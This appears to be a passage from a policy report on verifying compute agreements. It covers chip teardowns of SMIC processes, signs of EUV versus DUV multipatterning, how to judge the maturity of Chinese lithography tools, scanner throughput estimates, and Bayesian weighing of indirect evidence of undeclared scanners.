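To see the wires, the analyst cuts through the die and images the cut face with an electron microscope. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on reverse-engineering chips, the cross-section shows the material and thickness of each layer, which the analyst needs to know to strip the layers one at a time with chemicals and polishing. The microscope captures only a tiny area at once, so a computer joins many overlapping images into a picture of each layer. Cutting and stripping both destroy the chip,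 so a laboratory needs several copies.

The main measurement is the pitch, the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. Analysts measure it for the wiring, the fins (thin upright ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current) and the gates that cross the fins and switch the current. They also measure the cell height, the height of the rows of transistors that make up the chip's logic. An analyst can then match the chip to one in a database of known technologies, according to *CRESS* (2026), a paper on the security risks of reverse engineering.

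In June 2026, SemiAnalysis published a detailed example from its new laboratory. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro with a cheap MediaTek phone chip that TSMC made on its N6 process. Ahmad and Wagner cut each chip in two directions, because wires in neighbouring layers run at right angles and a cut shows only the wires that cross it. One cut appeared to go through the graphics processor, but it showed rows with three fins of one type and five of the other, which would be very odd for logic. X-ray analysis showed that the cut had gone through a block of memory beside the graphics processor.

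### The finest pitch in one exposure

The resolution formula in export lists also gives the finest pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure. A pitch covers one line and one gap, so it is twice the smallest feature:

pitch = 2 × K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

For the best immersion scanners, 193 ÷ 1.35 is 143 nanometres. At the lowest possible K, 0.25, the pitch is 71 nanometres. Chip plants need some margin and work at a K of about 0.27 to 0.28, which gives a pitch of 76 to 80 nanometres. For today's main EUV scanners, 13.5 ÷ 0.33 is 41 nanometres. Plants can't push K as low with EUV, partly because its patterns vary more at random. A K of 0.32 to 0.37 gives a pitch of 26 to 30 nanometres.

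The table gives pitches in nanometres. The middle row applies today's values of K to the smaller aperture of ASML's early EUV machines, which in practice printed larger pitches than these.

| Scanner | Limit for one exposure | Practical for one exposure | After doubling | After quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, aperture 1.35 | 71 | 76 to 80 | 38 to 40 | 19 to 20 |
| EUV, aperture 0.25 | 27 | 35 to 40 | 17 to 20 | Not in use |
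| EUV, aperture 0.33 | 20 | 26 to 30 | 13 to 15 | Not in use |

Any pitch between about 20 and 76 nanometres could therefore come from either kind of scanner. Intel uses EUV to make its Panther Lake processors, whose tightest wires have a pitch of 36 nanometres. SMIC is thought to have no EUV scanner, yet its tightest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres. A home-built EUV scanner with a small aperture might print nothing finer than SMIC already prints, so a searcher who waits for smaller pitches could miss it.

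Transistor density has the same weakness. Ahmad and Wagner calculate 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's N+3 process, which doesn't use EUV, and 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, which does. SMIC compensated for the lack of EUV partly through layout, for example by placing electrical contacts directly over the working part of the transistor.

### Marks of multipatterning and EUV

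Since size doesn't settle the matter, analysts look for traces of the steps that made the pattern. The thin-film method of multipatterning can leave uneven gaps. Suppose the printed lines have a pitch P and a width W, and the film on their sides has a thickness t. Once the plant has removed the lines, the gaps between the films are alternately

W and P − W − 2t

When printed lines 20 nanometres wide, at a pitch of 80, are coated with a film 20 thick, the gaps in the finished pattern are all 20 wide. If the printed lines come out one nanometre too wide, the gaps alternate between 21 and 19, which is a sign of doubling. Quadrupling adds a second film to the lines formed by the first, and the pattern then repeats every four lines. In wiring layers the films usually become the insulation, so the wires alternate in width instead of the gaps.

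The film method can only make parallel lines, so the plant needs further masks to cut them where wires should end. The method also often leaves unconnected pieces of wire behind. EUV can print bends and short pieces directly. A bent wire in a layer too fine for one DUV exposure would therefore be good evidence of EUV. Straight wires are weak evidence against it, because designers of EUV chips also mostly keep their finest wires straight.

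The small holes that connect one layer to the next may be more useful. An immersion scanner can't print closely packed holes in one exposure, so the plant splits them across several masks. Each mask has its own alignment error, which shifts all its holes together. An analyst could strip the chip down to that layer, measure the positions of thousands of holes and check whether they fall into groups with different shifts. If individual holes are randomly misplaced by one nanometre, the average position of 1,000 holes is known to about 0.03 nanometres. A shift of one nanometre between groups would be obvious, provided the microscope's image isn't distorted. Holes that all share one shift, at a pitch well below 76 nanometres, would point to EUV.

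EUV also leaves more random variation. An EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a 193-nanometre photon, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, roughly typical for EUV, about 2,000 photons land on a square ten nanometres wide. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, the number absorbed typically varies by 5 per cent from one square to the next. This variation roughens edges and occasionally leaves a hole missing or two wires touching.

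The film method produces lines of more even width, because the film has an even thickness and both of its edges follow any wobble in the printed line. In a single exposure the two edges wobble separately, so the width varies more. Etching and polishing remove part of this difference before the chip is finished, so rough edges are weaker evidence than bends or groups of shifted holes.

### What teardowns found in SMIC's chips

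SMIC was selling 7-nanometre-class chips by 2022, but the teardown that drew wide attention was of the Kirin 9000S in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone that went on sale at the end of August 2023. *The Fab visualizations*, a narrative account of the episode, says that TechInsights had sent subscribers its first results by 4 September. According to this account, the die measured 107 square millimetres and had 13 layers of wiring, its transistor pitches were between those of SMIC's 14-nanometre process and TSMC's first 7-nanometre one, and the cross-section showed no sign of EUV. The account is a retelling and so a weak source for the details, but Fedasiuk and Torres also write that SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips without an EUV machine.

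Some teardowns have corrected overestimates of SMIC. When Huawei sold a laptop with a 5-nanometre-class chip, the Kirin 9006C, people suspected that SMIC had made it. According to 3DTested's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC*, TechInsights found that TSMC had made the chip, which dated from 2020, so Huawei had apparently used old stock. TechInsights later found that another Huawei laptop chip, the Kirin X90, was made with N+2, the SMIC process used for the 2023 phone chip.

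The Kirin 9030 appeared in Huawei's Mate 80 phones in late November 2025. Observers had guessed that it was made on a 5-nanometre process, a 6-nanometre process or an improved N+2. On 11 December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3, a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology made without EUV and well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching the 5-nanometre class. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns size and the second performance, but anyone who read only the second would probably overrate the process.

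Ahmad and Wagner's measurements of the Kirin 9030 Pro show how SMIC probably made the chip. The table gives the pitches they measured, in nanometres, and the last column applies the limits for an immersion scanner.

| Feature | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | What an immersion scanner needs at the N+3 pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 30 to 32 | 34 | Quadrupling |
| Gates | 57 | 57 | Doubling |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 | About 40 | Quadrupling |
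| Second wiring layer | 38 | 57 | Doubling |
| Third wiring layer | 40 | About 40 | Doubling |
| Fourth wiring layer | 44 | About 40 | Doubling |

The second wiring layer has a pitch of 38 nanometres, which is half of 76 and the finest that doubling allows. In the lowest layer, wire widths range from 21.5 to 24 nanometres, which Ahmad and Wagner interpret as the four-line repeat that quadrupling leaves. heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes layers that SMIC apparently exposes up to four times. But quadrupling with films needs only one exposure for the lines, plus others for the cuts.

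The fins were harder to interpret. In the processor cores, the spacing between pairs of fins alternated between 78 and 88 nanometres. That could have come from an unusual mix of printed lines 110 and 120 nanometres apart, or from lines 128 nanometres apart that SMIC quadrupled and then partly removed. The more complicated fin pattern in the memory block made the second explanation more likely, so an analyst with only one cut through the chip might have chosen wrongly.

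The two laboratories don't entirely agree about how much the gate pitch shrank. According to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, TechInsights found little improvement in fin or gate pitch over N+2, while Ahmad and Wagner report a gate pitch 9.5 per cent smaller. Both laboratories found the biggest change in the wiring, where 3DTested quotes the TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy as expecting "significant yield challenges" from multipatterning.

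### How sure the analysts are that SMIC used no EUV

TechInsights and SemiAnalysis both state without qualification that SMIC reached N+3 without EUV, but the evidence from the chip supports a narrower claim. Ahmad and Wagner write that they can distinguish "double versus quadruple patterning, not lithography wavelength". They didn't assign any layer of the TSMC chip to EUV, although TSMC uses EUV for some layers of N6, so their method would have missed a known use of EUV.

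The lowest wiring layer is the best evidence that SMIC lacked EUV in production. An EUV scanner could print its 32.5-nanometre pitch in one exposure, so a plant with enough of them would have little reason to use quadruple patterning. The quadrupled fins are weaker evidence, because plants with EUV often still make fins that way to keep them uniform. For holes and cuts, the claim that SMIC used no EUV rests partly on the fact that nobody has sold it a working EUV scanner, which doesn't rule out a scanner built in secret.

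Holes and cuts are also where a first home-built EUV scanner would be most useful, because one exposure could replace several difficult ones. A plant with only one unreliable machine could go back to immersion scanners whenever that machine broke down. The resulting chip would have the same pitches and quadrupled wires as N+3, so only examining the stripped layers from above would be likely to reveal the difference.

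TechInsights' later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the whole set of masks, the lithography technology used for each layer, and the dimensions of the holes. The company sells the layer-by-layer results to subscribers. A government that suspects a secret EUV scanner should buy the analysis and ask TechInsights for which layers it identified the lithography from marks in the chip and for which it assumed it.

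Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre without EUV, close to TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Its third wiring layer would need a pitch of about 35 nanometres, which immersion scanners could reach only by pitch quadrupling. If a future SMIC chip has that pitch but lacks the four-line repeat that quadrupling leaves, EUV would be the obvious explanation.

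Huawei's newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro for the Mate 90 phones of October 2026, consists of two stacked dies of about 121 square millimetres. According to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), the analysis firm Kurnal Insights published photographs of them on 30 September. An online commentator concluded that SMIC had made the logic die on N+3 and the memory die on N+2. That is plausible, but it is based on photographs taken from above, which show no cross-section and can't reveal how SMIC printed the finest lines.

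Huawei claims that the new chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro. Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, reports that Huawei claims this gain at the same process node. The company counts the transistors in both dies but the area of only one. A searcher who didn't know this could mistake the 55 per cent rise for a sign of EUV. Huawei's figure for the older chip is also well above Ahmad and Wagner's 113 million, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Huawei plans to reach 295 million in 2031, which Ahmad and Wagner think implies a third layer of transistors, some use of EUV, or much harder use of DUV.

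### Whether a chip can reveal a home-built scanner

ASML says it has no EUV machine in China, so clear marks of EUV in a chip made there would mean that a home-built scanner exists or that ASML's record is wrong. The analyst would first have to rule out that the chip was made abroad. Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and an early customer for its 5-nanometre one, so EUV chips with Huawei's name on them have been in China for years. Pitches and cell height can usually distinguish TSMC's processes from SMIC's, but they may not show which Chinese plant made a chip, because SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong.

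Immersion scanners are much harder to identify, because ASML's and China's use the same wavelength and can make the same pitches. There seems to be no public example of anyone identifying a scanner's maker from a finished chip. In principle each machine leaves traces, because every lens has small errors that make lines slightly wider in some places than in others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2004) mapped these variations for a new ASML scanner in *Characterization of ACLV for advanced technology nodes using scatterometer-based lens fingerprinting technique*. But they knew which machine they were studying and could use a measuring technique designed for the purpose.

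An analyst with a shop-bought phone has none of these advantages. Six dies the size of the Kirin 9050 Pro's fit into one 26 by 33 millimetre exposure field, so each die records only part of the lens's errors. Etching, polishing and the mask add errors of their own. The analyst would also need chips known to come from a Chinese scanner for comparison. If Yuliangsheng's machines do contain used Zeiss lenses, even a perfect map of lens errors might look like that of an old ASML machine.

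Overlay might work better, because Chinese scanners probably align layers less well. A cross-section shows how far each connecting hole sits from the centre of its wire. Neighbouring holes have nearly the same error, so each chip provides roughly one independent measurement per pair of layers. If the alignment errors of Chinese scanners vary twice as widely as those of ASML's, an analyst with about a dozen chips from different wafers would detect the difference nine times in ten, while wrongly suspecting ASML's machines one time in twenty.

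That estimate is optimistic because badly aligned chips tend to fail their tests, which leaves the better ones for sale. It also assumes that one scanner printed the layer on all dozen wafers, whereas a plant may use several. And the analyst has to choose the right layer. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, and a plant trying out a Chinese scanner would sensibly start with the easy ones, where poor alignment does no harm.

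Chinese plants also try to make domestic machines behave like foreign ones. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that they often calibrate a Chinese tool by placing it beside a foreign one and running the same experiments on both. The report covers chipmaking tools in general, but a scanner calibrated this way would make chips that differ less from those made on a foreign scanner.

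Electrical measurements might help identify a chip's origin without a microscope. *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, a study by Helinski, Cole and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, compared copies of the same test chip made at two plants. Each chip carried 512 small circuits whose resistance, capacitance or speed depends on slight variations in manufacturing. Using measurements from 159 chips, a program could tell the two plants apart with up to 98.7 per cent accuracy.

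The same program could distinguish two batches from one plant, with up to 98.8 per cent accuracy. A difference between two groups of chips therefore doesn't show that different scanners made them, because two batches from one scanner might differ as much. To isolate the scanner, the researchers would need many batches from each machine. They also designed the chips themselves, at 350 nanometres, a size that plants used in the 1990s. A phone chip doesn't have circuits like these that outsiders could measure.

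Counting chips doesn't help either. China has several hundred DUV machines, and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 or so immersion scanners it bought in 2024 could process several million 7-nanometre-class wafers. A dozen Chinese-made scanners would add too little output to show in Huawei's sales.

Inspectors inside a plant could do much better than those who have only the finished chip. They could have each declared scanner print a standard test wafer and record its pattern of lens and alignment errors. Later they could pull wafers from the production line just after exposure, before etching blurs the pattern, and look for errors that match no declared machine. They would have to repeat the tests regularly, because the pattern changes when engineers adjust the lenses or replace parts. A plant could keep the undeclared machine idle during visits, so inspectors would need the right to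 choose wafers without notice.

### Late evidence, and only from chips on sale

A teardown can begin only after the chip is on sale. At a day or more per lithography step, a wafer with 80 steps takes about three months to process, and the plant must then test and package the chips before they go into phones. TechInsights named the Kirin 9030's process about two weeks after the launch. Its fuller study of structures and materials, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), came out on 13 March, and the reconstruction of the masks came later. A chip with subtle signs of EUV might therefore be on sale for half a year before anyone recognised them, and the scanner that made it would have been working for months before that.

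The chips that matter most to an agreement on AI are harder to get than phones. Huawei's AI processors go to data centres, mostly in China, and a state that secretly made ten thousand of them wouldn't sell any. Laboratories would depend on smuggled, stolen or second-hand samples. They may also learn little from these about current Chinese production because, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, the Huawei AI processors shipped in 2025 mostly contained dies that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect.

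China has also made the work harder for TechInsights, the best-known laboratory. It put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei's Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 Process*. TechInsights still had a Huawei Mate 80 within weeks of its launch, because phones are easy to buy. An agreement could cover chips that aren't on sale by requiring each plant to hand over a few AI processors from every batch, with the batch number. Inspectors would then have samples months before any reached a shop, but only from plants that the state had declared.

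## Telling a research tool from a production tool

Most news about Chinese lithography comes when a laboratory produces EUV light or a company delivers a machine for tests, long before there is a chip to take apart. A searcher who finds a machine at that point has to judge how close it is to making chips. The gap can be long. ASML shipped its first full-size EUV machines in 2006, but the first products made with EUV did not go on sale until 2019.

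### The stages from light to chips

The table splits the work into eight stages and places ASML's EUV programme and the two main Chinese programmes on them, as of December 2026.

| Stage | What would show it | ASML's EUV machines | Shenzhen EUV prototype | Aishengna immersion scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light at the right wavelength | A power measurement | By 2006 | Yes | Yes |
| Light focused through the complete optics | A measurement where the wafer will sit | By 2006 | Yes, but the optics need more work | Yes |
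| First printed pattern | Microscope pictures of lines in resist | Early 2006 | Not reported | Very probably |
| Full-field exposure | A sharp pattern of 26 by 33 millimetres | August 2006 | Not reported | Very probably |
| Overlay good enough for chips | Measurements on many wafers, or working test chips | Test chips in 2008 | Not reported | No figures published |
| Steady running | Wafers a day over many months | 2018 to 2022 | No sign | No figures published |
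| Several identical machines | Deliveries or serial numbers | 2010 to 2013 | One known machine | Five reportedly delivered |
| Wafers in a production line | Chips on sale | 2019 | No | No |

Most of ASML's dates come from *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history on the company's website. Reuters wrote that ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but according to Hofman, that was when ASML gave a small team modest resources to start building one. Reuters may have been thinking of the Engineering Test Stand, a prototype that an American consortium including ASML unveiled that year. ASML therefore probably had no working machine in 2001 that forecasters could compare with the Shenzhen machine.

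ASML shipped two demonstration EUV tools in August 2006, one to imec in Belgium and one to a college in Albany, New York. ASML (2006) called them research systems, although they had met its targets for full-field exposure and overlay. The Albany machine made the first full-field EUV test chips in 2008. In 2010 ASML sent its first pre-production machine to Samsung, and it sent six more to other customers before shipping its first production model in 2013.

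ASML had delivered seven pre-production machines years before it could keep one running fast enough for a chip plant. A state that pays for its own machines can also build several before the first one works well. A batch of identical machines is therefore good evidence that the state is committed to the program, but weak evidence that the machines perform well.

Printed patterns are also weak evidence of a production tool. The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, more than 30 years before anyone sold a product made with EUV. Full-field exposure is much stronger evidence because it requires full-size mirrors, and mask and wafer stages that move together to within nanometres. A laboratory that only studies EUV light or resist needs none of this equipment.

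### Where the two Chinese machines stand

According to Reuters' sources, the Shenzhen machine had EUV light in its optics by early 2025. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China would have made "meaningful progress" if the light source had enough power, was reliable and did not cause too much contamination. Nobody has published evidence on the source's power, reliability or contamination.

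Reuters reported that the Shenzhen machine had produced no working chips, which would also be true of a machine that had printed hundreds of test patterns. Tom's Hardware went further, stating that the machine had not yet exposed a wafer. The machine had therefore reached at least the second stage by December 2025, and may have reached the third or fourth since. Huawei confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV tools but gave no performance figures.

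The AI Futures Project's match with ASML's demonstration tools seems generous, because those tools could expose a full field before they left the factory.

The Aishengna scanners are further along. DIGITIMES reported in July that the first five had entered validation, in which a chip plant runs test wafers through a new machine and compares the results with those of a machine it trusts. A delivered scanner has only started validation and may fail it. TNW reported in September that plants were still testing domestic scanners, and that Lin Qingyuan, the Bernstein analyst, expected them to take several years to approach the productivity of ASML's machines.

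Tom's Hardware would treat production wafers with published throughput and yield as the main sign of success, but Aishengna may never publish those figures. A second order from a plant that has finished testing its first machine would be easier to find. It would be weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the plant might be ordering to comply with Beijing's rule on buying Chinese equipment.

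### Source power and conversion efficiency

Source power is the usable EUV light, in watts, at the point where the light leaves the source and enters the scanner's optics. Engineers call this point the intermediate focus. For a source that uses a laser,

source power = laser power × conversion efficiency × share of the light that reaches the focus

Conversion efficiency is the share of the laser's energy that becomes EUV light within a narrow band around 13.5 nanometres. *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency* (2026) gives the usual definition, which counts only light sent into the half of space in front of the target. The "40%" in its title is a relative gain. The best efficiency previously reported for the type of laser in the study was 4 per cent.

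Today's ASML sources use up to 40 kilowatts of laser power and deliver 600 watts of EUV light, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. At an efficiency of 5.5 per cent, 40 kilowatts makes 2,200 watts of EUV light, so about 27 per cent of that light reaches the focus. The rest misses the collector mirror or is lost on the way.

Lin Nan's group in Shanghai has reached a conversion efficiency of 3.42 per cent. With ASML's laser power and the same losses, that would give about 370 watts, which is enough for production. But the group doesn't have a comparable laser in a working source, and its experiments in *Experimental Study on EUV Radiation Characteristics* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025) still used solid tin instead of droplets. If a laboratory laser averaged 100 watts, the same efficiency would put less than one watt at the focus, compared with about one watt for ASML's pre-production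 machine of 2010.

Good conversion efficiency does not guarantee that an EUV light source will be used in production. The Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton once reported a best result of 5.2 per cent and an average of 4.7, when the industry's target for a first production scanner was 5.0, according to Silicon Semiconductor. Laser Focus World's *Gigaphoton achieves 92W EUV light source output at 4.2 percent CE* (2014) reports that the company's prototype reached 92 watts at 4.2 per cent. No EUV scanner on the market has used a Gigaphoton source.

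The discharge source at the Harbin Institute of Technology now produces around 100 watts, according to Tom's Hardware. In May 2025 TechInsights said China's discharge source was 20 times less powerful than Western technology, which would be about 30 watts if the comparison was with ASML's current sources. The Harbin group may have tripled its power in a year, or the two figures may refer to different points in the source. Power is always higher at the plasma than at the focus, so a searcher needs to know where the group measured it.

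Discharge sources can work in an EUV scanner. TechInsights writes that only one EUV scanner was ever delivered with a discharge source, to imec in 2011, but that count must leave out the 2006 demonstration tools, which also used tin discharge sources. All of these were research machines. ASML chose laser-driven sources for production because they could reach higher power.

Even ASML needs years to turn a demonstration into a product. It first ran a 1,000-watt source in April 2025 and plans to have it ready for customers by 2030. A company spokesperson told heise online that the tests were a research milestone, not a commercial one. A Chinese laboratory that announces 250 watts may likewise be years from a source that runs day and night.

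### Overlay, speed and availability

Export rules use the same-stage overlay figure, which is the lowest of the three that engineers quote for a machine. ASML's targets for the NXE:3800E appear in Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), in *EUV Industrialization*:

| How the engineers measure overlay | Target |
|---|---|
| Both layers on one machine and one wafer stage | 0.8 nanometres |
| Against reference wafers, to match other machines | 0.9 nanometres |
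| On customers' real chips | 1.4 nanometres |

A Chinese company could truthfully report the same-stage figure, and readers could wrongly compare it with ASML's figure for real chips. As a rough rule, the acceptable misalignment of a layer is a fifth to a third of the width of the finest feature. For lines 20 nanometres wide, that is 4 to 7 nanometres, or less with multipatterning.

For immersion scanners, the best benchmark is the NXT:1950i, the old ASML model that the Financial Times compared with Yuliangsheng's machine. It had an overlay error of 3 nanometres and exposed 175 wafers an hour, according to Raaijmakers (2021). Later machines in the series had an overlay error of 1.4 nanometres and exposed 275 wafers an hour.

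Availability is the share of time that a machine is ready to expose wafers. A fast machine can still produce few wafers if its availability is low. ASML's best machine averaged over 2,900 wafers a day for a week in June 2022, according to Maas and colleagues. The model was rated at 160 wafers an hour, or 3,840 a day, so it reached about 76 per cent of its rating that week.

Most machines did far less over a whole year. Half a million wafers a year is about 1,370 a day, or 36 per cent of the same rating. No EUV machine reached that in 2018 or 2019. One did in 2020, 15 did in 2021 and 51 did in 2022, by which time ASML had shipped 181. These figures count a wafer again each time it goes through the scanner. Chip plants therefore took several years to learn to run EUV machines steadily, even with help from ASML's engineers. A secret programme would have to learn this with its own staff, and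 probably on one or two machines.

### How many AI chips one scanner could make

The dose is the light energy that each square centimetre of resist needs. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a full wafer with 96 exposure fields of 26 by 33 millimetres needs about 25 joules. The NXE:3800E exposes a wafer about every 16 seconds, so the wafers receive 1.5 watts on average from a source of more than 500 watts. The mirrors absorb most of the rest, and the machine loses some light while it moves between fields.

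A simple rule fits ASML's machines fairly well:

wafers per hour ≈ 10 × source power in watts ÷ dose in millijoules per square centimetre

For the 250-watt NXE:3400B, the rule gives 125 wafers an hour at a dose of 20, which matches ASML's specification. For the planned 1,000-watt source, it gives 333 at a dose of 30, close to the 330 ASML expects. The rule underestimates the 500-watt NXE:3800E, which has faster stages and a more efficient source. It gives 167 wafers an hour, but van Gerven reports in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* that the machine exposes more than 220.

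Multiplying the machine's speed by the 730 hours in a month and by the share of those hours it spends exposing wafers gives the number of wafer passes a month. Dividing that by the number of EUV layers gives the number of finished wafers. Multiplying the finished wafers by the number of chips on each and by the yield, the share of chips that work, gives the monthly output of working chips.

The table shows this calculation for a modern production scanner, one that is a tenth as fast, and a slow one that also breaks down often and makes many bad chips. The shares of hours, numbers of layers and yields are assumptions. The chips are the size of Nvidia's H100.

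| | Production scanner | A tenth as fast | Slow and unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source power | 600 watts | 60 watts | 60 watts |
| Dose | 30 millijoules | 30 millijoules | 30 millijoules |
| Wafer passes per hour | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of hours spent exposing | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| EUV layers per chip | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Finished wafers per month | 3,650 | 365 | 146 |
| Chips per wafer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
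| Yield | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Working chips per year | 1.3 million | 131,000 | 21,000 |
| Time to expose enough wafers for 10,000 chips | 3 days | 4 weeks | 6 months |

The number of undeclared scanners that would matter depends on how many secret chips an agreement can tolerate. If ten thousand a year are too many, one machine is enough to break the limit, even one of the worst type, which is slow and unreliable. If the limit is a hundred thousand, the state needs one machine of either faster type or five of the worst. For a million, it needs one production scanner, eight machines that are a tenth as fast, or 48 of the worst. Inspectors can therefore miss a few crude machines if the limit is a million chips, but they have to find every machine if it is ten thousand.

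A 60-watt source is well within reach of Chinese laboratories. If Harbin's 100 watts were steady and measured at the focus, the rule would give 33 wafers an hour, and even the 15-watt source from the start-up Langdao would give five. But the rule assumes optics like ASML's, and slightly worse mirrors could halve these speeds.

Using EUV for fewer layers could raise output. VerWey cites ASML's estimate that a 7-nanometre chip needs nine EUV steps or 34 DUV steps. Immersion scanners still print most layers of every advanced chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. If China used EUV only for the five hardest layers, the slow and unreliable scanner could support 84,000 chips a year instead of 21,000. A builder can also lower the dose to 15 millijoules, which doubles the machine's speed but increases random variation in the pattern and reduces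 the yield.

The same arithmetic works for immersion scanners. If a Chinese machine exposed 33 wafers an hour, with 34 passes per chip and the reliability and yield of the worst column, it could make about 20,000 chips a year. At that rate, the five machines Aishengna planned for 2026 would together make about 100,000 chips a year, and the 20 planned for 2027 would add another 400,000.

These are all upper limits, because the plant also needs enough etching machines, resist and memory chips. Overlay affects the calculation only through the yield. If a scanner's overlay is too poor for the chip's finest layers, the yield is zero, however fast the scanner runs.

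### EUV equipment with other uses

Many laboratories have EUV equipment that will never make a chip.

| Equipment | Use | How it differs from a scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Synchrotron beamline | Studying materials, mirrors and resist | Shares an accelerator with other experiments and seldom has a wafer stage |
| Interference exposure tool | Testing how fine a pattern a resist can hold | Prints only repeating patterns and has no projection mirrors |
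| Mask microscope | Finding defects on masks | Sends the light to a camera |
| Small-field resist tester | Printing small test patterns | Exposes an area less than a millimetre across |
| Low-power plasma source | Inspecting masks, measuring chips | Has no mask or wafer stages |

Interference tools can cause the most confusion, because they can print finer lines than ASML's scanners. They cross two beams of EUV light so that the waves form stripes on the resist. If each beam arrives at an angle θ from the perpendicular, the distance from one stripe to the next is

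pitch = wavelength ÷ (2 × sin θ)

When two EUV beams each strike the wafer at 30 degrees from the vertical, they interfere to form lines with a pitch of 13.5 nanometres, about half the finest pitch that today's main EUV scanners print in one exposure. A laboratory could therefore announce that it had beaten ASML's resolution with a tool that can't print a circuit.

The same group may work on both scanners and harmless equipment. Lin Nan's team also develops a source with a wider spread of wavelengths for measuring chips (He, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Experimental Study on Highly Effective Broadband Extreme Ultraviolet Light Source*). So an order for tin targets or an EUV power meter from such a group is a lead only if something else suggests a scanner.

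An inspector inside the laboratory can usually tell a research tool from a production tool by its field size and stages. An agreement could exempt any tool that exposes less than a few square millimetres at a time and has no stages that move a mask and a wafer together. Someone could try to evade this limit by building a large chip from many small exposures, but that is too slow and error-prone to be worth much effort from inspectors. An H100 covers 814 square millimetres, so a tool with a field of one square millimetre would need more than 800 exposures for each layer of each chip, all joined within a few nanometres.

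### Claims that are easy to misread

A light source lacks a scanner's projection mirrors, stages and alignment system, but news reports often describe one as if it were the whole machine. In 2025 TechInsights called the Chinese discharge source "little more than a lightbulb" and complained that the media were describing it as an EUV tool.

Words such as "operational" and "prototype" can refer to several stages of development. Reuters' sources called the Shenzhen machine operational because it produced EUV light and they could test it. ASML's 2010 machine was also a working EUV scanner, but Hofman reports that customers took another nine years to release products made with EUV. A searcher who reads either word should find out which of the eight stages the speaker means and record that stage instead.

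## Combining the evidence and acting on a suspicion

Searchers usually find indirect signs, such as a glass order, a few engineers who have changed jobs or a new building, rather than a scanner itself. Each sign has several innocent explanations. The parties to an agreement therefore need a way to judge how much the signs prove together, and to decide what to do when the evidence is worrying but not conclusive.

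### How weak signs add up

An inspector starts with the odds that a suspicion was true before any new evidence arrived, called the prior odds. The inspector then estimates how likely the evidence would be if the suspicion were true, and divides that by how likely it would be if the suspicion were false. The result is the likelihood ratio, and

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence with a ratio of 1 changes nothing, because it is equally likely either way.

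Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 2 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 49, that an optics institute is secretly building an EUV scanner. The inspector then receives three pieces of evidence. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| New evidence | Chance of it if there is a scanner | Chance of it if there isn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a scanner afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
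| Unusual order for low-expansion glass | 40% | 8% | 5 | 9% |
| Cluster of hires from EUV teams | 30% | 10% | 3 | 23% |
| New guarded hall | 50% | 12.5% | 4 | 55% |

None of these signs alone would justify much alarm, but together they multiply the odds of an undeclared scanner by 60. That figure holds only if the signs are independent, meaning that seeing one makes another more likely only because it makes a scanner more likely.

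The three pieces of evidence would not be independent if one informant had reported them all. The inspector would then have only one piece of evidence, that the informant told this story. If an informant is four times as likely to tell it when it's true as when it's false, the probability rises from 2 to only 7.5 per cent. An invoice from the glass supplier would count as separate evidence, provided the supplier hadn't heard about the order from the same informant.

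A single innocent cause can also produce several signs. A secret satellite project might buy the glass, hire the specialists and build the hall. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the institute has such a project, and half of such projects would produce all three signs, the combined ratio falls from 60 to about 10 and the probability of a scanner to 17 per cent. The inspector should look for evidence that distinguishes a scanner from a satellite project. If regular hydrogen deliveries were 20 times as likely at an institute with an EUV scanner as at one without, finding them would raise the probability to 80 per cent.

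Checks that find nothing are also evidence. If the inspector had found the glass order but had looked for new hires and a new hall without success, the probability would be 4 per cent instead of 9. A searcher who examines 500 innocent institutes has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that shows all three signs by coincidence, even if the signs are independent. Anyone who reports a suspicious site should therefore say how many others they examined.

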